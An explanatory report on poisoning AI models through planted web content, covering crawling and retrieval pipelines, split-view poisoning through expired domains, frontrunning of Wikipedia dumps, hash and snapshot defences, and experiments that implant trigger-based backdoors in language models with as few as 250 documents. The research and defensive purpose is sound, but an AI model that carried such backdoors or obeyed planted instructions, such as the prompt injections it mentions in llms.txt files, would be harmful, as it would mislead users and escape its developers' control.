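# Poisoning AI models through planted web content, and who is responsible for preventing it

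## How web pages end up in AI models and their answers

Data poisoning means deliberately putting content into an AI model's data to change how the model behaves. It mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous number of examples. Most of those examples come from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Someone with no access to a company's computers can therefore try to influence its models by putting text online and waiting for a program to collect it. Many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer, so the same text can reach users even if the model was never trained on it.

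### From a web page to a trained model

A host is the party that runs a site or platform. For example, the host of a small gardening site might be an owner who publishes articles and lets readers comment on them. A host decides who may post and how long comments stay up. It can also ask automated visitors to keep out, usually through robots.txt, a text file that lists which programs may read which parts of a site, but compliance is voluntary.

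A crawler is a program that downloads web pages automatically, though the word also covers the organisation that runs it. Some labs (the companies and institutions that train models) run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Labs also use data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls a large sample of the web every month or so and gives the copies away. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), its crawler collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains between 7 and 20 August, and the archive was released on 24 August. About 700 million of the addresses were new to Common Crawl. An archive like this is a snapshot, a stored copy of web content as it was when collected. If the gardening page contained a false comment when the crawler downloaded it, the snapshot keeps that comment even if the owner deletes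 it from the page an hour later.

Much of the open research on language models relies on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and 100% of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. Commercial labs also use Common Crawl, which appears in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

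In November 2025, an investigation in The Atlantic contradicted Common Crawl's statements that it respects paywalls and publishers' requests to delete their content, according to the Wikipedia article *Common Crawl*. If the investigation is right, a request to remove a poisoned page from the archive might also fail.

The maintainer of a dataset (whoever publishes it) may release only a list of web addresses, called an index dataset, rather than copies of the content. Users then download the content themselves, sometimes years later. What is at an address may have changed by then, and Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which buying listed addresses was a means of attack.

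Before training, the dataset maintainer or the lab turns each page into plain text. Extraction software strips out menus and boilerplate and keeps the article, usually along with its comments. Filters then discard most of what is left. In the version of the Dolma 3 pipeline that Graf and colleagues ran, simple rules remove pages from blocklisted addresses and pages with too much repetition or too many symbols. A language detector keeps pages it rates as more than 65% likely to be English, and a classifier scores the quality of those pages, with a different cut-off for each topic. Deduplication removes repeated documents. None of these steps checks whether a statement is true, so a fluent false sentence about tomatoes and frost is about as likely to get through as a fluent true one. The chance that content planted on a page reaches the final training data is called its inclusion probability.

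The text that survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for these two models, the top bracket on the European form they fill in. The gardening comment might supply fifty of those tokens. Any effect it has is a tiny change spread over many parameters, and the finished model contains no file that corresponds to the page.

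After pretraining, the lab trains the model further on smaller, selected data. This stage, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Much of the data was never on a public web page. For example, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. The lab releases the model after post-training.

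The whole journey can take weeks or more than a decade. Anthropic dates the crawling for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026 and released the model on 23 July 2026. OpenAI gives a collection period of roughly March 2013 to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which reached the European market on 3 September. (OpenAI itself dates only from 2015, so somebody else presumably collected the oldest pages.)

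### Retrieval at the moment of answering

Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents while answering, without changing the model. As *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes, software finds documents on the web that match the user's question and appends them to the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The model then generates its answer from the combined text. If a user asks when to plant tomatoes outdoors, the gardening page may be one of a handful of documents in the prompt.

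Anthropic runs three programs that fetch web pages. ClaudeBot gathers material for training, Claude-SearchBot indexes pages to improve search results, and Claude-User opens a page when a user's question calls for it. A site owner can block any of them and admit the others. Blocking Claude-User or Claude-SearchBot makes the site less visible in answers. By blocking ClaudeBot, the owner tells Anthropic to leave the site's future material out of its training data, but this doesn't affect copies Anthropic already holds. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also honoured a general machine-readable signal for "no AI training", based on draft work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. If a site's robots.txt names ClaudeBot in a rule, that rule takes precedence over the signal.

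A false claim can reach users much faster through retrieval than through training. It can appear in answers as soon as a search index or a fetching program picks up the page, whereas a claim in training data has to wait for a new model. A retrieved page also influences an answer far more than a page in the training data does, because it competes with a few other search results rather than trillions of tokens. But it has this influence only when someone asks a question that brings it up in a search, while a claim absorbed in pretraining can affect answers even when the chatbot doesn't search.

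Once a page disappears from search results, it stops feeding into new answers through search, but a model trained on the page keeps whatever it learned. Sadeddine and colleagues give the example of personal data, which a model may still produce after the person has removed it from the web. The next model can also learn from an old copy of the page, because labs keep using archives that go back years.

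Retrieval and training differ most in how bad content can be removed. A host can delete a bad page, a search operator can delist it, and a lab can block the whole domain from its search tool. Any of these steps soon changes the answers. Graf and colleagues write that fixing a trained model may require retraining it from scratch, and even that works only if somebody knows which documents to leave out. Training the model further or blocking certain outputs takes less work, but either may hide a behaviour without removing it. Researchers are also studying ways to edit specific knowledge out of a finished model, which Sadeddine and colleagues discuss as a possible remedy for leaked personal data.

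### What counts as poisoning

Some poisoning aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or other pattern chosen by the attacker. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary testing will probably miss the problem. Graf and colleagues mention that an attacker could make a model respond with nonsense to certain phrases, so that users get no useful answers on a topic. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In their own experiments, the planted text favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the researchers measured whether the model's preferences shifted in general.

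The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, usually measured in tokens. Graf and colleagues tested rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Even the lowest of these can require a lot of planted text if the corpus is very large. For example, 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about two million comments of fifty tokens each.

Poisoning is deliberate by definition. A gardener who posts the wrong date for the last frost by mistake may introduce an error into a future model's training data, but that is not poisoning. A filter cannot distinguish the gardener's sentence from the same sentence written by a saboteur. Intent therefore matters for assigning blame, but hardly matters to a lab that wants clean data.

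Language models now write a good deal of what appears online, and later models that train on this text carelessly can lose accuracy and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Unlike poisoning, nobody publishes the text to cause this harm. Labs also choose to train on machine-written text. For example, OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with its own earlier models, including GPT-5.6.

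Prompt injection comes closer to poisoning. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, hoping that an AI agent reading it will follow them instead of its user's. The attack happens while the agent reads the page and does not change the model's parameters. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files from its July 2026 crawl, which site owners write to guide language models, and found prompt injections in a few. The files are now in an archive that labs use for training, so text written to hijack an agent could also become training data.

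### Who controls which step

People who plant content have little control over it once they publish it. Graf and colleagues point out that site owners decide whether outsiders can add text to a page, labs and data providers such as Common Crawl crawl the web, and labs filter what is collected. The table lists the parties whose duties are at issue.

| Party | Control over training | Control over retrieval |
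|---|---|---|
| Planter | The wording of the content and where to publish it | The same |
| Host | Who can post, how long posts stay up, which training crawlers to turn away | Who can post, how long posts stay up, which search and fetching programs to turn away |
| Crawler | Which pages to copy, how often, and whether to delete copies on request | Which pages enter the search index and when to delist them |
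| Dataset maintainer | Whether to publish copies or addresses, how to filter, what to withdraw | None |
| Lab | Which data to use, how to filter it, when to retrain | Which search results reach the model and how the model treats them |

One company may have several of these roles, as Anthropic does when it crawls, trains and searches. The roles can also be split between companies. Sadeddine and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model from the provider that offers it to the public, because a business can build a search product on a model that another company trained. In that case, the provider can delist a bad page but cannot retrain the model.

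### How much labs disclose about their web data

For most commercial models, an outsider who discovers a poisoned page cannot find out whether the model trained on it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. On average, the companies satisfied 31% of the indicators about how they acquire data and 15% of those about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. IBM satisfied all of them. On data acquisition, Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored 0%. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure, but they attribute much of the variation to the companies' own choices, and IBM's result supports this explanation.

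European law has since led developers to disclose a little more. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no such summary from any leading developer. Enforcement began on 2 August. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that lacked one. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's got a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5's got a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French company, got an A+ for both, so the form itself doesn't prevent a developer from writing a good summary.

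The large labs describe the websites they use only in general terms. OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "community and general-interest sites", and Anthropic lists categories such as technical documentation and reference sites. Full lists would be risky because they would show attackers where to publish. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that most companies also name Common Crawl without saying which of its dated crawls they used. The risk of helping attackers is a weaker reason for withholding those dates. With a date, anyone who found a planted page could look it up in the matching archive, although only the lab would know whether the page had passed its filters.

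## Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots: split-view and frontrunning poisoning

For years, researchers who studied data poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter a dataset, and measured the resulting harm. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get anything into a widely used dataset. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and the security company Robust Intelligence, found two ways to do so, which they named split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. They revised the paper in 2024 for a security conference.

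Split-view poisoning affects index datasets, which list web addresses rather than storing copies of the content. An attacker changes what a listed address serves after the list is compiled, so later downloaders get different content from what the maintainer saw. Frontrunning poisoning affects sites such as Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and which publish snapshots on a schedule. An attacker makes a malicious edit just before a snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even though moderators soon remove it from the site.

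Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker has little money or skill and no inside knowledge, and that everyone who maintains the data, downloads it or writes the downloading tools behaves honestly. They leave aside more demanding methods, such as breaking into a website or pressuring its owner, because an attacker does not need them.

### Why a list of addresses cannot guarantee its content

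Most of the index datasets in the study are collections of images. The best known is LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, which lists more than five billion image addresses and the text that accompanied each image. LAION's *Questions, answered* explains that the organisation downloaded the images to score how well they matched their text, then discarded them. Researchers who want the images must download them again, and LAION suggests using a free program called img2dataset. A stored copy would take up several hundred terabytes, and distributing it would raise privacy and copyright problems. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same work, Carlini (2023) said that you don't distribute a dataset of five billion images.

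Suppose such a list includes a photograph from the small gardening site, with the caption "tomato seedlings". The owner retires and stops paying for the domain. Domain registrations are leases, so once this one lapses, anyone can register the name and serve any file from the old address. The new owner can't change the caption or add entries to the list, but everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new owner's picture, labelled as tomato seedlings. The new owner doesn't need to know who will download it or when. Criminals were already buying lapsed domains for other purposes, including domains that had belonged to defunct banks and domains from which other websites loaded code.

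Carlini and colleagues measured how much of each dataset was exposed in this way. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. The revised paper added three datasets from 2023.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |
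| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% |
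| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% |

(The three LAION datasets from 2022 together make up LAION-5B.)

Older datasets generally have a larger share of images on expired domains, as one would expect if domains lapse steadily, but age doesn't explain everything. COYO-700M had a larger share than CC3M, which is four years older. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some of the earliest sites' domains had lapsed before it was finished. On the day of its release, 30 August 2022, about 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000, were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total.

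Some expired domains aren't for sale at an ordinary price because speculators hold them. When Carlini and colleagues counted only domains that a registrar offered for sale, $1,000 was enough to control at least 0.01% of every dataset in the table, and 0.61% of FaceScrub. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year at 2023 prices. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M. Earlier poisoning experiments had often needed no more than 0.01% of the data.

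### Who was still downloading the images

Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people are still downloading it. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of the ten older datasets and logged requests from August 2022. They didn't poison any data. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading programs skip, so downloaders got the same files as if the domains had stayed unregistered. A notice on each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

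About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from ordinary visitors and general crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a machine as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the listed images under their control, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. For CC3M, this test cut the number of internet addresses in a month from 2,401 to 64. Most of these machines also requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so anything other than a dataset download would be unlikely to follow it.

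Over six months, more than 800 downloads passed the test, and each could have picked up poisoned images. LAION-400M alone accounted for at least ten a month. The true number is probably higher, since the count excludes anyone who spread a download over several machines or took only part of a dataset, as people usually do with the largest ones. For example, the smaller LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, and someone downloading it might request only a few of the images on the six domains.

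The logs don't record what the downloaders did next. A download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for training a commercial image generator. The 800 downloads are opportunities for an attacker, and some may never have led to a model that anybody used.

To see whether anyone had already taken such an opportunity, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, for which they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten images. One fitted the pattern, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the original owners had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the site had only re-encoded its images.

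LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers instead compared numerical summaries of the images from November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious.

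This is decent evidence that nobody had attacked these two datasets on a large scale by the summer of 2022, but it is much weaker evidence against small attacks. A sample of a few thousand domains out of millions could easily have missed somebody who altered a few dozen images on one obscure domain, and the check of CC3M skipped the smallest domains.

### What a thousand altered images did to a model

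Earlier experiments had poisoned models trained on about three million images, and the attacker could change both the images and their captions. The owner of a lapsed domain can change only the images, and LAION-400M is more than a hundred times larger than those earlier datasets. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning still worked under these conditions by altering their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model on it.

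The model was a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. Developers use CLIP models to sort images into categories and in safety filters. The experiment had two goals. The first was to make the model mislabel one chosen picture, for example as an apple. The second was to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion block a harmless picture as sexual content. For each goal the researchers chose ten targets, and for each target they replaced 1,000 images on domains that were for sale, leaving the captions unchanged. The domains for each goal would have cost less than $1,000 in total.

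The model gave the wrong label to 60% of the targets, and the filter misjudged about 90% of the harmless pictures. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only ten targets. A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or one in 400,000. But to save money, the researchers trained a single model on all twenty attacks at once, so the altered images may have made up as much as 0.005% of its training data. The experiment doesn't show whether each attack would have worked as well alone, though there is no obvious reason the others would have helped.

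The damage was also narrow, since each successful attack affected one picture selected in advance rather than the model's labels in general. This makes such an attack hard to notice, because a developer who tests the model on thousands of ordinary pictures would see nothing wrong. It also limits what an attacker gains from each thousand images. Other researchers have since measured how the effect in language models, which learn from text, depends on the amount of poisoned data.

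### Why a reverted edit stays in a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia is a popular source of training text because it is large, fairly reliable and free to reuse. Its share of training data has shrunk as datasets have grown, at least in English. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but 1.5% of the Pile, a later open dataset. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is smaller still.

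Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site for a dataset, so people who train models use its official snapshots, known as dumps. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. But a false sentence that is live when Wikipedia takes the snapshot stays in the dump after editors remove it from the site. Everyone who trains on that dump also trains on the sentence, even if it was live for only ten minutes.

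In the period that Carlini and colleagues studied, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, took nearly a day to copy the English edition and copied the articles in a regular order. The researchers found that an outsider could estimate when a given article would be copied, typically to within an hour. They made no edits themselves, because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise articles and waste volunteers' time. Instead, they used the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022 to measure how long editors took to undo one another's changes. Roughly 32% of the reversions took more than an hour.

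They then combined the two measurements. An edit misses the snapshot if it comes after the article has been copied, or so early that somebody reverts it first. For each article, the researchers calculated the chance that a single edit would avoid both problems. Averaging the results over English Wikipedia, they estimated that such edits would reach the snapshot in 6.5% of articles.

This figure is a lower bound, because Carlini and colleagues resolved each uncertainty about the copying time against the attacker. When the exact time was unknown, they used the earliest possible moment to decide whether an edit came too late and the latest possible moment to decide whether someone would already have reverted it. The estimate does favour the attacker in two other respects, since it ignores Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts, and it uses the timing that turned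 out best in hindsight. Nobody could make false edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia in one day without being noticed, and Carlini and colleagues write that rates of this size would be unlikely in practice. The estimate is more informative about one person who wants to change a few articles and has a real chance of getting a false edit into the permanent snapshot even if the editors do their job.

### Smaller language editions

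The researchers repeated the analysis for Wikipedia editions in 35 other languages, and 22 of these were easier to poison than the English edition. The estimated share of articles that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

The main reason is that snapshots of small editions are more predictable. Copying a small encyclopedia takes less time, so the time at which any one article is copied can vary less. Fewer articles change between snapshots, which keeps the speed of copying steady. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates similar to English.

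The lowest estimates may reflect a lack of data rather than a lower risk. The researchers inferred copying times from the surrounding edits, so they had little evidence for editions with few edits. Because they always resolved uncertainty against the attacker, their estimates for these editions were low. They name Slovak and Slovenian as small editions whose estimates are very low for this reason.

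Poisoning Wikipedia also puts speakers of smaller languages at greater risk. The rest of the web has less text in their languages, so Wikipedia makes up more of a model's training data. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias. A false statement in a small edition may be the only account of its subject that a model is trained on in that language, without the many other pages on the subject that English training data would include.

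### Checking each image against a hash

Carlini and colleagues proposed a standard remedy for split-view poisoning, which is to check each image against a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainer computes the hash when collecting the image and publishes it next to the address. Anyone who downloads the image later can compute the hash again and discard the file if the two differ, as they would if a new owner of the gardening site had swapped the picture.

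Checking hashes also rejects images that websites have changed for ordinary reasons. The researchers tested the check on CC3M, for which they had the files from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Sites had resized, cropped or re-encoded most of the other 1.8 million. A user who ran the check would discard 62% of the images still online and be left with a third of the original dataset. The earlier search of CC3M had found no malicious domains, so nearly everything discarded would have been harmless.

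A perceptual hash is a more tolerant kind of fingerprint that stays the same when an image changes only slightly. Using these hashes, which COYO-700M includes, would save many of the resized images. But researchers have shown that an attacker can make an altered image match the original's hash, so they offer little protection against a deliberate attack. For now, users have to choose between a secure check and one that keeps most of the data.

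A hash also shows only that content hasn't changed since the hash was computed, so an image that was already false when the maintainer collected it will pass the check. LAION collected LAION-5B in 2022 but computed the hashes only in early 2023, so an image replaced in between would also count as genuine.

Finally, the hash check works only if people run it. PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the oldest datasets in the study, already came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one that could verify them.

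### Copying Wikipedia in random order, or holding the snapshot for a day

Hashes don't protect against frontrunning, because the false text was already in the snapshot when Wikimedia made it. Carlini and colleagues suggested two changes to how Wikimedia produces the snapshots.

The first is to copy the articles in random order. If the process takes 24 hours and nobody can tell when a particular article's turn will come, an attacker has to keep a false edit in place all day to be sure of success. The researchers put the average time to a reversion on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours has a 2.5 in 24 chance of being there at the moment of copying, so the share of articles protected is

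$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90.$$

The 10% of edits that would still get through under random order isn't directly comparable with the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate and the 10% is an average with no safety margin. A fairer comparison uses the finding that 32% of reversions take more than an hour, which is about how far ahead an attacker would have to act under a predictable schedule. By that measure, random order reduces an attacker's chances from about a third to about a tenth.

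The calculation assumes that a reverted edit stays reverted, and it may be slightly optimistic. By the researchers' figures, about a tenth of reversions take more than a day, and these alone would add 2.4 hours to the average. Unless editors revert almost all the other edits very quickly, the true average is more than 2.5 hours and the protection is somewhat less than 90%.

The second suggestion is to hold the snapshot for a day before publishing it. During that day, trusted editors continue correcting the live articles, and Wikimedia applies their corrections to the stored copy. On English Wikipedia, about 50% of reversions happen within five minutes of the edit and 90% within a day, so a hold would cut the share of vandalism that survives from 50% to 10%. Only corrections by trusted editors should count, since otherwise an attacker could use the same day to tamper with the copy. The delay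 is unlikely to matter to a lab that will spend months preparing a model.

Neither change helps with an edit that nobody notices. The reversion times cover only edits that somebody eventually undid, so the remaining 10% were corrected slowly, and false statements that nobody has ever corrected are missing from the data. The figures also describe English Wikipedia, which has many volunteers watching for bad edits. A day's hold would presumably catch less in a small edition, where a bad edit can go unseen for a week.

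### What the maintainers did

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of the ten original datasets about the problem before publishing. Hashes of the images are now available for six of them: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They told Wikimedia about the frontrunning problem, and researchers there acknowledged it.

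The three datasets from 2023 in the table came out after the first version of the paper, and none included hashes. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack worked only where this standard protection was missing, so it exposed no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. They compared the problem to well-known software flaws that still cause harm because programmers don't always apply the known fix. They also said LAION-400M's hashes are optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one."

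LAION found a second use for its hashes. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset. According to LAION (2024), it then compared the hashes that it had computed because of the poisoning study with lists from child-protection organisations. This allowed it to remove 2,236 links without opening a single one of the images. The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* describes it as a list of addresses with a hash for each image file. (LAION gives the hash types as MD5 and SHA1, which are older than the SHA-256 that Carlini and colleagues report.)

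LAION writes that the hashes ensure that no unknown images can enter a training set built from the list. That is true only for users who run the check, and img2dataset doesn't run it by default. In October 2026, the tool's page on PyPI, from which programmers install it, documented version 1.47.0. This version computes and saves a hash for every image it downloads, but doesn't compare it with anything unless the user turns on verification. The *img2dataset* page recommends verification to users who want to be "extra safe" and adds that some of the rejected images are still good. The tool does protect website owners by default, by skipping images whose site sends a signal against use in AI.

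This matters because index datasets are still in use. In May 2026, one English-language part of Re-LAION had 1,781 downloads in a month on the sharing site Hugging Face, where LAION asks users for contact details first. Those are downloads of the list, so we don't know how many people then fetched the pictures or whether they checked them. LAION's *Open by default* also describes a dataset of 1.3 billion video addresses on particular platforms, and LAION has downloaded 80 million of the videos. A large platform is unlikely to let its domain lapse, so expired domains should be much less of a problem for this dataset, although videos can still disappear.

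Wikimedia has changed its snapshots since the study, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia (2026) decided in January to issue them once a month instead of twice and to publish a new kind of export beside the old files. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) describes the new exports as coming from a stored table of page histories, and gives reliability as the motive. Neither record mentions poisoning, random order or a hold. Wikimedia's download page now marks the old text dumps as deprecated, but Wikimedia has no plans to retire the old system's file of current articles, which one volunteer reported using for several programs. The monthly schedule gives attackers half as many opportunities for frontrunning, and it may be the only one of these changes that clearly makes frontrunning harder.

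A lab could also act without waiting for Wikimedia. Wikimedia's *Analytics Datasets* include a public edit history, updated monthly, that marks edits that were later reverted. A lab could look up each article version in its snapshot and replace any that editors had since reverted. This would have the same effect as a hold, and the lab could give editors weeks instead of a day to catch bad edits. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's paid service for large users, also supplies "credibility signals" with its articles and added more of them in April 2023.

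Common Crawl was not among the ten datasets, and Carlini and colleagues do not report approaching it. Since it distributes stored copies, all of its users get the same version of a page, and later changes at the original address do not affect them. But neither of the proposed defences would protect it much. Checking a hash requires a trustworthy original to compare with, and about a third of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to Common Crawl. A hold helps only if editors correct the page in the meantime, and on most websites the only editor is the owner, who may have planted the content. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. They leave the details to future work, along with broader schemes for recording where data comes from.

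### Real cases since the study

When Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, they still knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. In *Warning*, a news report on the Wikipedia problem from around 2024, GZERO Media likewise said that researchers considered data poisoning mostly hypothetical. Security analysts still take the possibility seriously. For example, INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes a case study of Wikipedia as a "primary vulnerability vector".

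The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred than it may seem. The comparison of image datasets ended in August 2022, before most of the publicity. If a dataset has no hashes, an investigator would need a copy of the original files to prove that an image had changed, and LAION had discarded its copies. Frontrunning leaves better evidence because anyone can compare Wikipedia's public edit history with an old dump. But most of what they found would be ordinary vandalism that the dump happened to capture, and nothing in the text would show whether the editor was targeting a language model.

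## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider can get altered content into widely used datasets. How much an attacker needs depends on whether poisoning takes a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. If the share matters, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because the same planted documents make up less of their larger training sets. If the number matters, a larger training set gives no such protection, and may even help the attacker by including more pages where planted text could appear.

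Suppose 250 documents are enough to poison a small model trained on 12 billion tokens. Poisoning a commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 208,000 documents if the attacker needs the same share of the training data, but still only 250 if the attacker needs the same number of documents.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the data

Pretraining a model for an experiment is expensive, so researchers had mostly studied poisoning in post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining data and check whether the effects lasted through post-training. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the forerunner of Dolma 3. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then used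 clean data to train each model to be a helpful and harmless chatbot, first by imitating good answers and then by learning to prefer the better of two answers.

They tested four attacks, each on separate models.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
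| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Favour one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | A consistent bias towards the planted choice |

Without the trigger, the models poisoned to produce gibberish wrote as fluently as clean ones. The belief attack, by contrast, could affect anyone who asks about the topic. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts by checking which of two opposing answers the model assigned a higher probability to. The test is sensitive because even a small shift counts as a success if it changes which answer is more probable.

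When the trigger was present, the jailbreaking attack often made the model's answers to harmful requests incoherent, but no more harmful than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour, in which case a more capable model might still learn it.

The researchers then repeated the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%.

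Zhang and colleagues argued that an outsider could realistically plant 0.1% of a training corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of theirs, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which would amount to almost 0.3% of the corpus. But Carlini and colleagues thought such rates unlikely in practice, and Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is much smaller. The result at 0.001% is therefore more worrying than the main result at 0.1%.

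Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, replicated two of the four attacks on a newer 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for context extraction and 0.01% for gibberish, and both attacks worked. They tested the model before any safety training, so the replication shows that the backdoors can be planted but not whether they survive that training.

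Neither study can show whether the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned documents matters. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant one million tokens. To separate the two, researchers had to change the size of the corpus while keeping the number of poisoned documents the same.

### 250 documents in models of different sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how many planted documents it takes to change a model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and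 double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and amount of training data. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran each setup three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was the gibberish attack from the earlier study, which is harmless in itself and easy to measure during pretraining. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training.

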